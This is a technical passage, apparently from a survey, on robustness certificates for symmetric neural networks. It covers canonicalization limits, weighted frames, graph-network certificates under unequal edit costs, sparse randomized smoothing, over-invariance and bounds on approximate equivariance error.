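Cahill and colleagues proved in 2023 that a bilipschitz invariant of a finite group cannot be differentiable at an input with a nontrivial stabiliser, meaning an input that some non-identity group element leaves unchanged. For example, the list (2, 2) does not change when its entries are swapped. The lists (2 + t, 2 − t) and (2 − t, 2 + t) lie in the same orbit, so an invariant has the same value at t and −t. If it is differentiable at t = 0, its derivative there must be zero, so for small t its value changes by much less than |t|. But the orbit distance from (2, 2) is √2 |t|, so no positive α can satisfy the lower bound. The larger entry, 2 + |t|, avoids this problem because it has a kink at t = 0.

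Kinks do not weaken a Lipschitz certificate, since the absolute value has a kink at zero but a Lipschitz constant of 1. They are a problem for models that compute forces by differentiating an energy, because the force jumps where the energy has a kink. Smooth invariants such as polynomials avoid this problem, but they shrink the distances between nearby orbits around symmetric inputs.

### Why a standard pose can jump

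Another popular way to make a network invariant to rotation is to turn every input into a standard pose first. In the plane, we could rotate each cloud about the origin so that its first point lies on the positive x-axis. Suppose a cloud is already in this pose, with its first point at (e, 0) for some small positive e and its second at (1, 0). If the first point moves to (0, e), a distance of 1.41e, the rule rotates the whole cloud by 90 degrees to bring that point back to the positive x-axis. This puts the second point at (0, −1), a distance of 1.41 from where it was. With e = 0.001, the standard pose moves a thousand times as far as the input. This ratio grows without limit as e shrinks, so the map from input to standard pose has no Lipschitz constant, even though it is exactly invariant to rotation.

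Aligning clouds by their principal axes has a similar weakness when a cloud is equally spread out in two directions. Schuchardt and Günnemann aligned clouds this way in their 2022 experiments, but their certificates were unaffected because smoothing does not require the base model to be continuous.

Choosing the canonical pose differently would not help. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no continuous canonical form exists for rotations of point clouds in two or more dimensions when the cloud has at least as many points as dimensions. The same is true of reorderings of two or more points in the plane or in space.

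The reason is easiest to see for reorderings. A canonical form lists the points in some order, and if the form is continuous, that order cannot change while the points move without colliding. If two points in the plane trade places without meeting, the final cloud is a reordering of the first, so both must have the same canonical form. But because the order has not changed, the two points' positions are now swapped in the list, so the form cannot be continuous. On a line, two points cannot trade places without colliding, so sorting gives a continuous canonical form.

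### Averaging over several poses

Averaging the network's output over several poses can remove the jumps. But Dym and colleagues show that if the poses are weighted equally, an average over orderings is guaranteed to be continuous only when it includes all n! of them, and that no finite number of poses is enough for rotations of the plane.

Their remedy is a weighted frame, a set of poses whose weights depend on the input and fall to zero wherever a pose is about to jump. For rotations of the plane, each point defines a pose by being rotated onto the positive x-axis. Its weight falls to zero when its distance from the origin drops below a fixed fraction of the farthest point's distance. In the example above, the first point gets no weight and the jump disappears. The method needs at most n runs of the network for n points. In three dimensions the limit is n(n − 1), or about a million runs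 for 1,024 points. For reorderings, the method sorts the points along several directions and gives little weight to a direction in which two points nearly tie. If no two points coincide, 2,048 directions are enough for 1,024 points in three dimensions.

Dym and colleagues tested reorderings on MNIST digits converted to clouds of 100 points. A plain network reached 25.5% accuracy, and sorting the points along the x-axis raised this to 85.6%. Weighted frames reached 88.4% and 88.7% when predictions were averaged over 25 sampled orderings, but only about 75% with one. They measured accuracy and did not certify or attack the networks.

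Continuity alone does not give a useful certificate, and Dym and colleagues leave open when such averages have bounded Lipschitz constants. Even a bounded constant can be large. Suppose one point lies at distance 1 from the origin and 1,023 others lie at distance 0.5, where their weight has just reached zero. Moving the single point sideways by a small amount t turns the pose by about t radians, which shifts every other point by about t/2. The combined shift of all the points is about 16t, so the certified radius can shrink to about a sixteenth of the radius for the network alone.

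Averaging over the whole group avoids this loss. Sverdlov and colleagues show that it leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. It may, however, reduce the margins. Averaging over the quarter turns of a square image takes four runs of the network and makes it exactly invariant. Averaging over all orderings of a large point cloud is infeasible, and averaging over continuous rotations requires an integral.

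### An untested route for continuous rotation

The results of Blum-Smith and colleagues suggest a way to certify a network against all rotations without choosing a pose. If the centred cloud is stored as a matrix X with one point per column, XᵀX contains the inner products of all pairs of points, which do not change under rotation or reflection. Its matrix square root is bilipschitz with α = 1 and β = √2. For the clouds {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} and {(0, 1.1), (0, −1)}, which are 0.1 apart after the best rotation about the origin, the square roots are 0.12 apart. A network with constant L applied to this square root would be exactly invariant to rotations, reflections and translations, with a constant of at most √2 L.

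Nobody appears to have trained and certified such a network. A limited search of work since 2024 found no Lipschitz certificate stated in orbit distance, for continuous rotation or any other symmetry. The closest match, by Wang and colleagues, uses CLEVER, which estimates robustness from sampled gradients but does not prove it.

Size may be one obstacle, since the matrix for 1,024 points has about a million entries. The matrix also depends on the order of the points and is the same for a molecule and its mirror image. Blum-Smith and colleagues distinguish the two by adding a rescaled determinant for every choice of three points, which adds another 178 million numbers for 1,024 points.

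## How are graph networks certified when node order is arbitrary?

Many experiments on graph networks use citation networks such as Cora-ML. Each of its 2,708 nodes is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and 1,433 yes-or-no attributes record which words a paper contains. The graph network predicts each paper's topic from its own words and those of nearby papers. The papers are numbered arbitrarily, so a certificate should also hold for every renumbered copy of the graph.

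### Edit distance with unequal costs

A computer stores such a graph as two tables of zeros and ones, an attribute matrix with one row per node and an adjacency matrix that records the edges. Schuchardt and colleagues measure the change from one graph to another with the same numbering by

d_in = c_X⁺ × (attributes inserted) + c_X⁻ × (attributes deleted) + c_A⁺ × (edges inserted) + c_A⁻ × (edges deleted).

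The user chooses the four costs, and setting one to infinity rules out that kind of change. Unequal costs make sense when some changes are harder than others. For example, a fraudster on a social network can easily add links but may be unable to remove links between other people.

Renumbering both graphs in the same way moves the tables' entries but never turns an insertion into a deletion, so the action is isometric. The action-induced distance is therefore the graph edit distance, which is the minimum total weight of the edits needed to turn the clean graph into one with the same structure as the perturbed graph.

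Suppose inserting an edge costs 2 and deleting one costs 1. The clean graph is a line with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the perturbed graph is a star with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Without renumbering, the change takes two insertions and two deletions, for a total cost of 6. If we renumber the star so that its centre is node 2, we only need to replace 3–4 with 2–4, so the edit distance is 3.

With unequal edit costs, the distance between two graphs depends on direction. If adding an edge has cost 2 and deleting one has cost 1, the distance from the clean graph to a graph with one extra edge is 2, but the distance back is 1. The action-induced distance still applies because its derivation doesn't assume that the original distance is symmetric.

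Computing the edit distance is NP-hard, but certifying an equivariant network does not require computing it, because a certificate for one numbering of the nodes holds for every numbering. *Towards Metric-Faithful Neural Graph Matching* (Shivottam and Mishra, 2026) describes neural networks that estimate the distance, but an estimate cannot show that a certificate covers a particular graph, because it may be too low.

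### A deterministic certificate, step by step

Earlier deterministic certificates for graph networks allowed only costs of 1 or infinity. Schuchardt and colleagues extended five of them to other costs, mostly by solving knapsack problems. In a knapsack problem, the task is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total cost stays within a budget.

One of the five is the convex relaxation that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019 for graph convolutional networks (GCNs) whose attributes an attacker may change. A GCN layer computes

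Z = Ã H W + b,

where H holds the current values at each node, Ã averages them over the node and its neighbours, and W and b are trained weights. All layers but the last then replace negative entries of Z with zero, an operation called ReLU. The last layer gives each node a score for each class.

A node keeps its label if the score of its predicted class stays above every other score. The certifier looks for the lowest margin between the predicted class and each other class that a perturbation could produce. An exact search is intractable because the attributes can only be 0 or 1 and ReLU is not linear, so the method searches a larger set that is easier to handle. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, it is positive for every allowed perturbation.

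The budget limits how far attribute changes can move a hidden value. Suppose the budget is 4, each insertion uses 2 units of it, and each deletion uses 1. Suppose also that one entry of Z in the first layer is −0.2 on the clean graph, and only five attribute changes affect it: two insertions that would raise it by 0.9 and 0.5, and three deletions that would raise it by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The budget allows both insertions, which add 1.4; one insertion and two deletions, which add at most 1.5; or all three deletions, which add 0.7. The entry can therefore reach at most 1.3.

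The user can also limit the changes at each node. If the insertion worth 0.9 and the deletion worth 0.4 are at the same node and its limit is 2, the attacker cannot make both, and the best total falls to 1.4.

An exact algorithm finds the best selection at each node for every number of insertions and deletions, then combines these selections across nodes while tracking the total cost. The experiments use a faster method that allows fractions of a change and selects the changes with the most value per unit of cost first. Without the node limit, it selects the insertion worth 0.9, the deletion worth 0.4 and half of the insertion worth 0.5. The total of 1.55 slightly exceeds the true maximum of 1.5, so the upper bound of 1.35 on the entry is loose but valid. A second knapsack normally gives the lower bound, but here no change lowers the entry, so the bound is −0.2.

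The method relaxes ReLU when an entry z has a negative lower bound R and a positive upper bound S. It allows the pair (z, output) to be any point in the triangle with corners (R, 0), (0, 0) and (S, S), so the output is at most S(z − R)/(S − R). For example, if R = −0.2 and S = 1.35, the output is at most about 0.87(z + 0.2).

**One budget for both entries.** Suppose a second entry also starts at −0.2 and has five changes of its own with the same values and costs. Let the margin be 2 minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs, which makes it 2 on the clean graph. Interval bound propagation, a simpler method that Schuchardt and colleagues also extended, uses only the separate bounds. These allow both outputs to reach 1.35, which would reduce the margin to −0.7, so the method gives no certificate.

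That calculation uses the budget of 4 twice. The convex relaxation also lets attributes take any value between 0 and 1, but it applies the budget to all changes together. The largest total then comes from the two insertions that contribute 0.9 each, one for each entry. The outputs add up to at most 0.87 × 1.8 = 1.57, so the margin is at least 0.43 and the label is safe. The true lowest margin is 0.6. If each insertion also used 1 unit of the budget, all four would fit within it and reduce the margin to −0.4, changing the label.

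In a real network, the certifier solves a dual problem, which has a multiplier for the budget constraint. Any nonnegative multiplier gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so the certifier does not have to find the best one. The best multiplier is the value per unit of cost of the last change that the knapsack selects. In the example it is 0.392, and multiplying it by the budget of 4 gives 1.57 again. Unequal costs change only the 2019 method's bounds on the hidden values and its comparison of each change's value with its cost times the current multiplier.

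On Citeseer, another citation network, raising the insertion cost from 1 to 4 increased certified accuracy at a budget of 25 from 6.6% to 23.4%. Raising the deletion cost had no noticeable effect. On Cora-ML, the convex relaxation certified edit distances above 50, while interval bound propagation certified distances only up to 10 and was too loose to show any effect from changing either cost. Training a network and certifying it for 100 budgets took 9.7 minutes with the convex relaxation and 1.2 minutes with interval bounds.

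### Smoothing with sparse noise

Randomized smoothing works for any network, whereas each deterministic method works only for certain ones, but the noise has to suit graphs, which usually have few edges. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculate that flipping each entry of the adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random edges to a version of Cora-ML with 2,810 nodes. That is 28 per node, when the average node has only 6.

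Sparsity-aware noise deletes each existing edge with probability p⁻ and adds each missing edge with a much smaller probability p⁺. It can perturb attributes the same way. The smoothed network takes a majority vote for each node and stays equivariant to node renumbering.

Suppose an attacker inserts r⁺ edges and deletes r⁻. As in Gaussian smoothing, the proof finds the worst classifier that returns the top class with probability p around the clean graph. The noise acts on each possible edge independently, so only the changed edges matter. We group the noisy graphs by how many of the changed edges differ from the clean graph. All noisy graphs in a group have the same ratio between their probability under noise around the clean graph and their probability under noise around the perturbed graph. This leaves r⁺ + r⁻ + 1 groups to examine, regardless of the graph's size. An earlier method needed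 a number of groups that could grow as the fourth power of the number of nodes.

Suppose the noise adds each missing edge with probability p⁺ = 0.001 and deletes each existing edge with probability p⁻ = 0.8, and the top class has probability p = 0.9 under noise around the clean graph. If the attacker inserts one edge, the worst-case classifier returns the top class only on noisy graphs without that edge. Noise produces such a graph with probability 0.999 from the clean graph and 0.8 from the perturbed one, so the top class keeps a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.8/0.999 = 0.72. The bound falls to 0.58 after two insertions and 0.46 after three, which is too low to guarantee the label.

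Deletions do less damage, because the noise removes most edges anyway. After r deletions, the top class's probability is at least 1 − 0.1 × (0.999/0.8)^r, which stays above one half for up to seven deletions.

Schuchardt and colleagues turn these separate radii into an edit-distance certificate by checking every combination of insertions and deletions that the budget allows. With the same costs and budget as before, now applied to edges, only three combinations need checking because they cover all smaller ones.

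| Insertions | Deletions | Lowest probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.76 |

All three exceed one half, so the certificate holds at edit distance 4. It also holds at 5 but fails at 6, which allows three insertions.

Using different noise probabilities for insertions and deletions certifies many more changes than uniform noise does. For attribute changes, Bojchevski and colleagues found that equal flip probabilities of 0.1 certified about two insertions or two deletions for the average node, while p⁺ = 0.01 and p⁻ = 0.8 certified 4.9 insertions or 12.7 deletions. Certificates were slightly weaker when both edges and attributes could change than when only one could.

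### Why insertion costs matter on Cora-ML

Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML with the edge probabilities from the example, p⁺ = 0.001 and p⁻ = 0.8, and left the attributes unchanged. They drew 1,000 noisy graphs to choose the labels and 1,000,000 to certify them, with α = 0.01. Raising the insertion cost clearly increased certified accuracy at a given budget, while raising the deletion cost had almost no effect. They found the same pattern with two other architectures, on Citeseer, and for attribute changes.

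They take this as a sign that insertions are much more effective at changing the model's predictions, which earlier attacks also suggested. But the smoothing results are weak evidence for this, because the certificate depends on the network only through p. In the example with p = 0.9, the certified edit distance is 2 when both changes have a cost of 1. Doubling the insertion cost raises it to 5, while doubling the deletion cost instead leaves it at 2. Any network with the same p would give the same results, so the asymmetry comes from the noise. The convex relaxation gives better evidence, since it analyses the network's weights and shows the same pattern for attributes.

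Deletion costs can matter too. Schuchardt and colleagues used a deterministic method to certify edge changes for networks that classify whole graphs. On PROTEINS, a collection of small graphs, certified accuracy was 61.2% with a deletion cost of 4 and an insertion cost of 1, and 55.6% with the costs swapped. They suggest that the different task, the pooling of information from the whole graph, or the much smaller and denser graphs may explain the difference.

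Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the graph a user receives may already contain edges that an attacker added. Deleting those edges would recover the clean graph, so the user needs a certificate for deletions to know that the clean graph would have had the same label. Noise that only deletes edges, with p⁺ = 0, made these certificates considerably stronger. If the distance weights insertions and deletions differently, deletions from the received graph should likewise get the weight of the attacker's insertions.

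In the Cora-ML experiment, a noisy graph keeps on average about 1,060 of the 5,278 edges and gains about 3,660 random ones, so the network presumably relies largely on the words in each paper. This noise creates a trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. *AuditVotes* (2025) aims to ease this trade-off with an augmentation step that improves the noisy graphs and with conditional smoothing, which counts only some of the votes. Its tests include Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed and the much larger Amazon2M. Its certificates hold in edit distance only if both added steps treat renumbered graphs alike.

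Attacks have improved as well. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for harmful edge changes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack. A variant reduces the number of predictions that can be certified on the attacked graph, but it does not disprove any certificate.

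### Many labels under one perturbed graph

A certificate for one node considers the graph that is worst for that node, and another node may have a different worst graph. An attacker who wants to change many labels has to do so with a single graph. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, call the guarantee for this case collective robustness and define it as

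the minimum, over all perturbed graphs within the budget, of the share of nodes that keep their labels.

In the definition of equivariant-robustness, the output distance is then the number of labels that differ once any renumbering is undone, and the tolerance δ is the maximum number of labels that may change.

Suppose three nodes have certificates for up to 1, 1 and 2 changes, and no single change can affect more than one of them. At a budget of 4 changes, no node's own certificate guarantees its label. But changing all three labels would take at least 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 changes, so at least one must stay the same. Such gains depend on each change affecting only nearby predictions. In a two-layer GCN, a node's prediction depends only on nodes at most two edges away, so changes in one part of a large graph leave most labels unchanged. Noise that inserts random edges weakens this argument, because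 any node may then influence any other.

Chen and colleagues derive collective certificates from single-node ones in a post-processing step. Their single-node method, unlike smoothing, certifies the original network. It bounds each hidden value by linear functions of the attributes, which is more precise than using fixed numbers. It also gives lower and upper bounds on the share of robust nodes, and the gap between them is the share left undecided.

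### Soft matching and string edits

Optimal-transport distances between graphs match nodes softly rather than one to one. In 2022, Jin, Yu and Zhang certified graph classifiers against changes measured by such a distance. Soft matchings can compare graphs of different sizes but may fail to distinguish different graphs.

The doubly stochastic distance that Shivottam and Mishra use can be zero between graphs with different structures. Two graphs with adjacency matrices A and A′ have the same structure if some permutation matrix P satisfies AP = PA′. The distance allows P to be any matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, and measures how far AP is from PA′. For example, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles have an edit distance of 4 if every edit counts as 1. But every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so matching each node equally to all six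 nodes of the other graph makes the doubly stochastic distance zero. A certificate of any radius in this distance would therefore require both graphs to have the same label. GCNs cannot distinguish these two graphs without node attributes, but a task may depend on whether a graph is connected.

Shivottam and Mishra prove that, within a fixed finite collection of graphs, the edit distance lies between two constant multiples of the soft distance. Their result excludes pairs such as the ring and the triangles. A user could apply the result to convert a certified radius from one distance to the other for graphs in the collection, but an attacker can create graphs outside it.

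The alignment problem is much easier for strings. Comparing "cat" with "cart" position by position, with a blank at the end of the shorter word, gives two differences. Moving the blank to give "ca_t" leaves only one. String edit distance is the number of differences under the best placement of blanks, and dynamic programming finds it efficiently because the characters must stay in order.

Huang and colleagues certified classifiers in this distance in 2023 with *RS-Del*, which smooths by randomly deleting characters. When the noise deletes an inserted character, the remaining string has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original. If the noise deletes each character with probability 0.9, a class with probability p on the original string therefore keeps at least 0.9p after one insertion. Deletion noise protects a graph against inserted edges for the same reason.

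### Changes that the certificates leave out

The graph certificates differ in the networks and changes they cover.

| Method | Network | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convex relaxation, linear bounds | GCN | Attributes |
| Bilinear programming | GCN | Edge deletions |
| Policy iteration | Network that spreads predictions by PageRank | Edges |
| Linearisation with a dual problem | One-layer GCN for whole graphs | Edges |
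| Sparsity-aware smoothing | Any, after smoothing | Edges and attributes |

All of these methods assume that the number of nodes is fixed, which is a serious gap for social networks, where an attacker can easily create accounts. They also assume that the attacker changes the graph only after training.

A possible remedy is to add blank nodes in advance, as some methods for comparing graphs of different sizes do. Adding a node would then mean giving edges and attributes to a blank one, at the usual costs. The network would have to ignore unused blank nodes, which smoothing would make harder because its noise would add random edges to them too.

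## What if the model's symmetries do not match the task's?

A classic certificate covers all transformed copies of an input only if the model shares the task's symmetries exactly. But a model may ignore transformations that change the correct answer, or respect the right symmetry only approximately. In some tasks, only small rotations are harmless, so the harmless rotations do not form a group.

### Too much symmetry

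A digit classifier that is invariant to all rotations must give a 6 and a 9 the same label, say 6. A certificate for its prediction on a 9 is valid, because no small perturbation changes the label, but the label is wrong. If all ten digits are equally common, the classifier is wrong on at least a tenth of its inputs, even though every input could have a certificate.

Predictions on the 6 are correct, but their orbit-based certificates cover every rotated copy, including the 9. Users can avoid this second error by using only transformations that belong to the task to enlarge the certified region. The first error remains because equivariant-robustness, like classic robustness, compares predictions with each other, not with correct answers.

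Networks can also be too invariant without any built-in symmetry. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguished between errors caused by excessive sensitivity to irrelevant changes and errors caused by excessive invariance to relevant ones. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained for robustness within an ℓp ball were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) confirmed this effect using human annotators to judge the true labels. If a ball contains images of two different digits, a certificate that the prediction is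 constant across the ball guarantees that the model misclassifies at least one of them.

Gosch and colleagues described the same problem for graphs in 2023 and called it over-robustness. The graph networks they tested often kept their prediction for a node after edge changes had altered its correct class. Detecting this requires knowing the correct answer for a perturbed input. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that this usually limits experiments to simple synthetic data or human judges.

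### Invariance training that goes too far

Graph algorithms need no human judges, because a computer can work out the correct answer before and after any change. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses a network that labels each edge of a graph as inside or outside the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that keeps the graph connected.

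Suppose an edge of weight 9 is the only link between nodes A and B, so it must be in the minimum spanning tree. Attaching a new node C to A by a single edge cannot change that, because an edge leaves the tree only if it is the heaviest edge on some cycle, and a single connecting edge creates no cycle. But if C is attached to both A and B by edges of weight 1 and 2, the three edges form a cycle and the edge of weight 9 leaves the tree.

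Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer on 16-node graphs. In some runs they added invariance training, which attaches a random subgraph by one edge and rewards the network for leaving the original labels unchanged. They then tested the transformer on 16-node graphs with attachments of the same size.

| Test | Standard training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| One-edge attachment: a label changes, wrongly | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
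| Two-edge attachment: the affected label changes, as it should | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Changed edge cost inside the graph: an affected label changes, as it should | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |

Accuracy on unchanged graphs stayed the same. Every subgraph attached during training had been harmless, so the network could satisfy the training objective by becoming less sensitive to attached subgraphs in general. An evaluation using only changes inside the graph would have missed the loss. The two answer-changing tests also differ in other ways, such as the cost of the connecting edges, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

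The task does not force this trade-off. Whether an edge belongs to the tree depends only on its block, a part of the graph that stays connected when any one node is removed. Dong and Qin ran the network with standard training on each block separately, which makes it exactly invariant to one-edge attachments. The wrong changes disappeared, and the response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%. The method requires knowing the right decomposition, which is unknown for most tasks.

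A learned invariance may guarantee little on larger inputs. On 64-node graphs that the network with standard training solved perfectly, attaching 64 more nodes by one edge changed at least one label in 53% to 66% of cases. The graph certificates in the previous section would not cover this change because they assume a fixed number of nodes.

### How an equivariance error enters the certificate

Many recent models for molecules learn rotation symmetry from randomly rotated training data, partly because networks with built-in symmetry can be 10 to 100 times slower. Such models are only approximately equivariant. Let η be the largest equivariance error near the clean input x, so that

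d_out(f(z), g⁻¹f(gz)) ≤ η for every g in G and every z within ε of x.

If f(x) also has a classic certificate with tolerance δ, the triangle inequality gives

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ d_out(f(x), f(x′)) + d_out(f(x′), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ δ + η.

The prediction is therefore equivariant-robust with tolerance δ + η. The bound η must hold throughout the ball around x, because the second term is the error at the perturbed input.

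If f has Lipschitz constant L, it is enough to bound the equivariance error at x itself. The rotated inputs gx and gx′ are at most ε apart, so f(gx) and f(gx′) are at most Lε apart at every orientation. Comparing f(x) with f(gx), and then f(gx) with f(gx′), gives a tolerance of Lε plus the equivariance error at x. This assumes the group also acts isometrically on the outputs.

These bounds are nearly tight for the earlier model that stretches the horizontal part of an arrow by a tenth. For ε = 0.1, its classic tolerance is 0.16 and its largest equivariance error near the clean cloud is 0.21, which add up to a bound of 0.37. The Lipschitz version gives 0.36. The attack described earlier, which shrinks the arrow and turns it by 90 degrees, reaches 0.34.

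For class labels, η can only be 0 or 1, so the calculation has to use the scores. If rotating x moves its list of scores by at most η, the margin radius m/(√2 L) becomes

(m/√2 − η)/L.

With a margin of 1.4 and L = 1, an error of 0.3 reduces the radius from 0.99 to 0.69, and the smaller radius holds for every orientation.

### Why an average error is not enough

Developers usually report an average equivariance error. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much of a model's mean squared error comes from imperfect symmetry, averaged over test molecules and random rotations. For a model that predicts atomic forces, this share fell to about 0.1% within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps.

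That is a good result for typical inputs, but it does not bound η. Suppose a model is equivariant except on one in 100,000 combinations of molecule and rotation, where the rotation changes the forces by ten times the model's typical error. The share is then 10² / 100,000, which is also 0.1%. An attacker would look for these combinations. The average limits how common they can be among random inputs and rotations, but it does not give a guarantee for each particular input.

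Shen and colleagues find that five to ten random rotations per molecule give a stable estimate of the average error. Bounding the maximum also requires a limit on how much the error can grow between tested rotations, which a Lipschitz constant provides. Suppose a classifier has L = 1 and a point cloud in the plane has coordinates with a total norm of 10. If we test the cloud at every whole degree, every rotation is within half a degree of a tested one. The cloud moves by at most 0.09 over half a degree, so the largest error found in the 360 tests, plus 0.09, is a proven value of η for that cloud. Rotations in three dimensions need far more tests.

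### Which published bounds are worst-case

Several recent papers offer theoretical bounds or measures of equivariance error, but not all of them can serve as η.

| Work | Over the group | Over inputs | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manolache and colleagues | Worst case | Worst case | Whole network |
| Rahman and colleagues | Worst case | Worst case | One linear layer |
| Berndt and Stühmer | Worst case | Average | Whole network |
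| Shen and colleagues | Average | Average | Whole network |

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, build each layer from an equivariant part plus γ times a non-equivariant part, and let training push γ towards zero. For n layers, they bound the equivariance error at every input by

2γ (M + Cγ)ⁿ⁻¹ n B² ‖x‖.

Here γ is the largest remaining weight in any layer, M is a Lipschitz constant for the parts, B limits how much the non-equivariant parts and the group action can lengthen a vector, and C is the larger of B and 1. With ten layers, γ = 0.01 and M = B = 1, the bound is 0.22 times the norm of the input. If M is 2 instead, the bound is 107 times the norm, which is too large to be useful. The formula also gives zero at x = 0, which cannot be right in general for layers with bias terms, because a constant added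 by an equivariant layer can pass through a later non-equivariant part and break the symmetry.

A user of this method can more simply set γ to zero after training and certify the resulting network. That network is exactly equivariant, so η is zero and no bound is necessary. Manolache and colleagues also bound how much this changes the output. In the first example the bound is about 0.10 times the input norm, again for layers without bias terms.

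Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, remove the parts of a layer's weights that respond most strongly to the group. For an invariant layer and rotations of the plane, their bound is π times a cut-off b, plus a remainder, measured relative to the sizes of the weights and the input. This bound is of little use when rotations by any angle are allowed. The response of each part is a whole number, the number of times it turns while the input turns once, so any cut-off that admits a non-invariant part is above 1 and the bound is above 3.14. The relative error can never exceed 2, because rotation preserves length. The bound is more informative for small rotations, because the largest permitted angle replaces π. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, it is 0.17b, plus the remainder.

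*Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, 2026) defines a "worst-case defect" as the largest equivariance error over the group, but averages the error for each group element over inputs. Its method still provides the quantity needed for a worst-case bound over inputs, which is the distance from a linear layer's weights W to the nearest equivariant weights P(W). If the group preserves lengths, the layer's error at any input x is at most 2‖W − P(W)‖ ‖x‖, where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On inputs of bounded norm, the whole network's error is at most the sum of the layers' error bounds, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the layers after it.

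### Making the symmetry exact

For a finite group, averaging repairs the symmetry completely. Replace f by

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum over all g in G of g⁻¹f(gx).

For the transformed input hx, the terms of the sum are g⁻¹f(ghx). If we write k = gh, each term becomes h k⁻¹f(kx), and k runs through the whole group as g does. If the group acts linearly on outputs, we can factor h out of the sum, so f̄(hx) = h f̄(x).

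Making a network exactly equivariant by averaging over a group takes one run per group element, which is 24 runs for the rotations of a cube and about 3.6 million for the orderings of ten nodes. Averaging over a random sample of a large group takes fewer runs but leaves some equivariance error.

Averaging the weights avoids the extra runs. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, its weight matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (4, 3), and the group swaps the two entries. Swapping both the rows and the columns of W gives (3, 4) and (2, 1), and the average of the two matrices, P(W), has rows (2, 3) and (3, 2). The same swap leaves P(W) unchanged. Berndt and Stühmer use P(W) to define a training penalty, but one could also replace W with P(W) in every layer before deployment. If the activations are equivariant, the whole network is then equivariant, and each prediction takes a single run. The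 number of operations needed to compute P(W) directly grows with the size of the group and, at most, the cube of the layer's width. Replacing the weights may also make the network less accurate.

Randomized smoothing allows a third repair, which follows from the conditions for equivariant smoothing given earlier. For each noisy copy, the smoothed model applies a random group element, runs the base model, and applies the inverse element to the output before combining the outputs. The outputs then have the right symmetry in distribution for any base model, so the smoothed model is exactly equivariant if the noise and the combining rule are also equivariant. This requires no additional runs of the base model and works for continuous rotations of a point cloud.

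Random rotations can lower p, because it becomes an average over orientations. Suppose a classifier returns the same top class on 99% of noisy copies in half of all orientations and on 60% in the other half. With σ = 0.5, its ordinary certified radius would be 1.16 or 0.13, depending on the orientation. With random rotations, p is about 0.8 and the radius is 0.41 in every orientation.

### Why rotating an image is not exact

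None of these repairs gives exact invariance to arbitrary rotations of a pixel image, because software cannot rotate a pixel image exactly by an arbitrary angle. After a rotation, the centre of each new pixel usually falls between the centres of old pixels. The most common solution, bilinear interpolation, sets the new pixel's value to a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. Each old pixel's weight is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance), with distances measured between centres in pixel widths.

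Interpolated rotations are not a group action, because rotating an image back does not always undo the first rotation. For example, suppose a black image has one white pixel of brightness 1 just to the right of the centre. A rotation by 45 degrees spreads it over three pixels with brightness 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. Rotating back by 45 degrees returns only 0.38 to the original pixel, and the rest of the brightness ends up in the pixels around it. Interpolated rotations are not isometric either, since the first rotation reduces the norm of the image from 1 to 0.65.

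An orbit-based certificate therefore does not apply to images rotated by software, except for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which move pixels without changing their values. Shen and colleagues used 90-degree rotations for a model that stores molecules on a cubic grid because they avoid the artefacts that other rotations introduce.

Rotation also moves the corners of an image out of the frame. Rahman and colleagues tested networks that first estimate an image's orientation and then turn it upright, which in theory makes them invariant. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this reduced the average invariance error from 0.27 to 0.10, but it also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 91.1%. They attribute the remaining error to the missing corners.

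### When only small transformations are harmless

A 6 rotated by 20 degrees is still a 6. For tasks where small transformations like this don't change the label, transformation-specific certificates prove that a prediction stays the same for every rotation, shift or change of size in a stated range.

For a whole group, such as all rotations of a point cloud, this guarantee is the ε = 0 case of the equivariant-robustness described earlier. The guarantee is weaker if it covers only a limited range of angles, and for interpolated images it is a form of classic robustness.

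DeepG, a method for computing such certificates, uses a relaxation. As an image turns, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve, and DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines. It finds the lower line as follows:

1. Compute the pixel's brightness at a sample of angles. Choose the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap, which limits how far the gap can fall between two angles.
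3. Divide the range of angles into short intervals and measure the gap at each midpoint. Lower the line until it must be below the curve everywhere.

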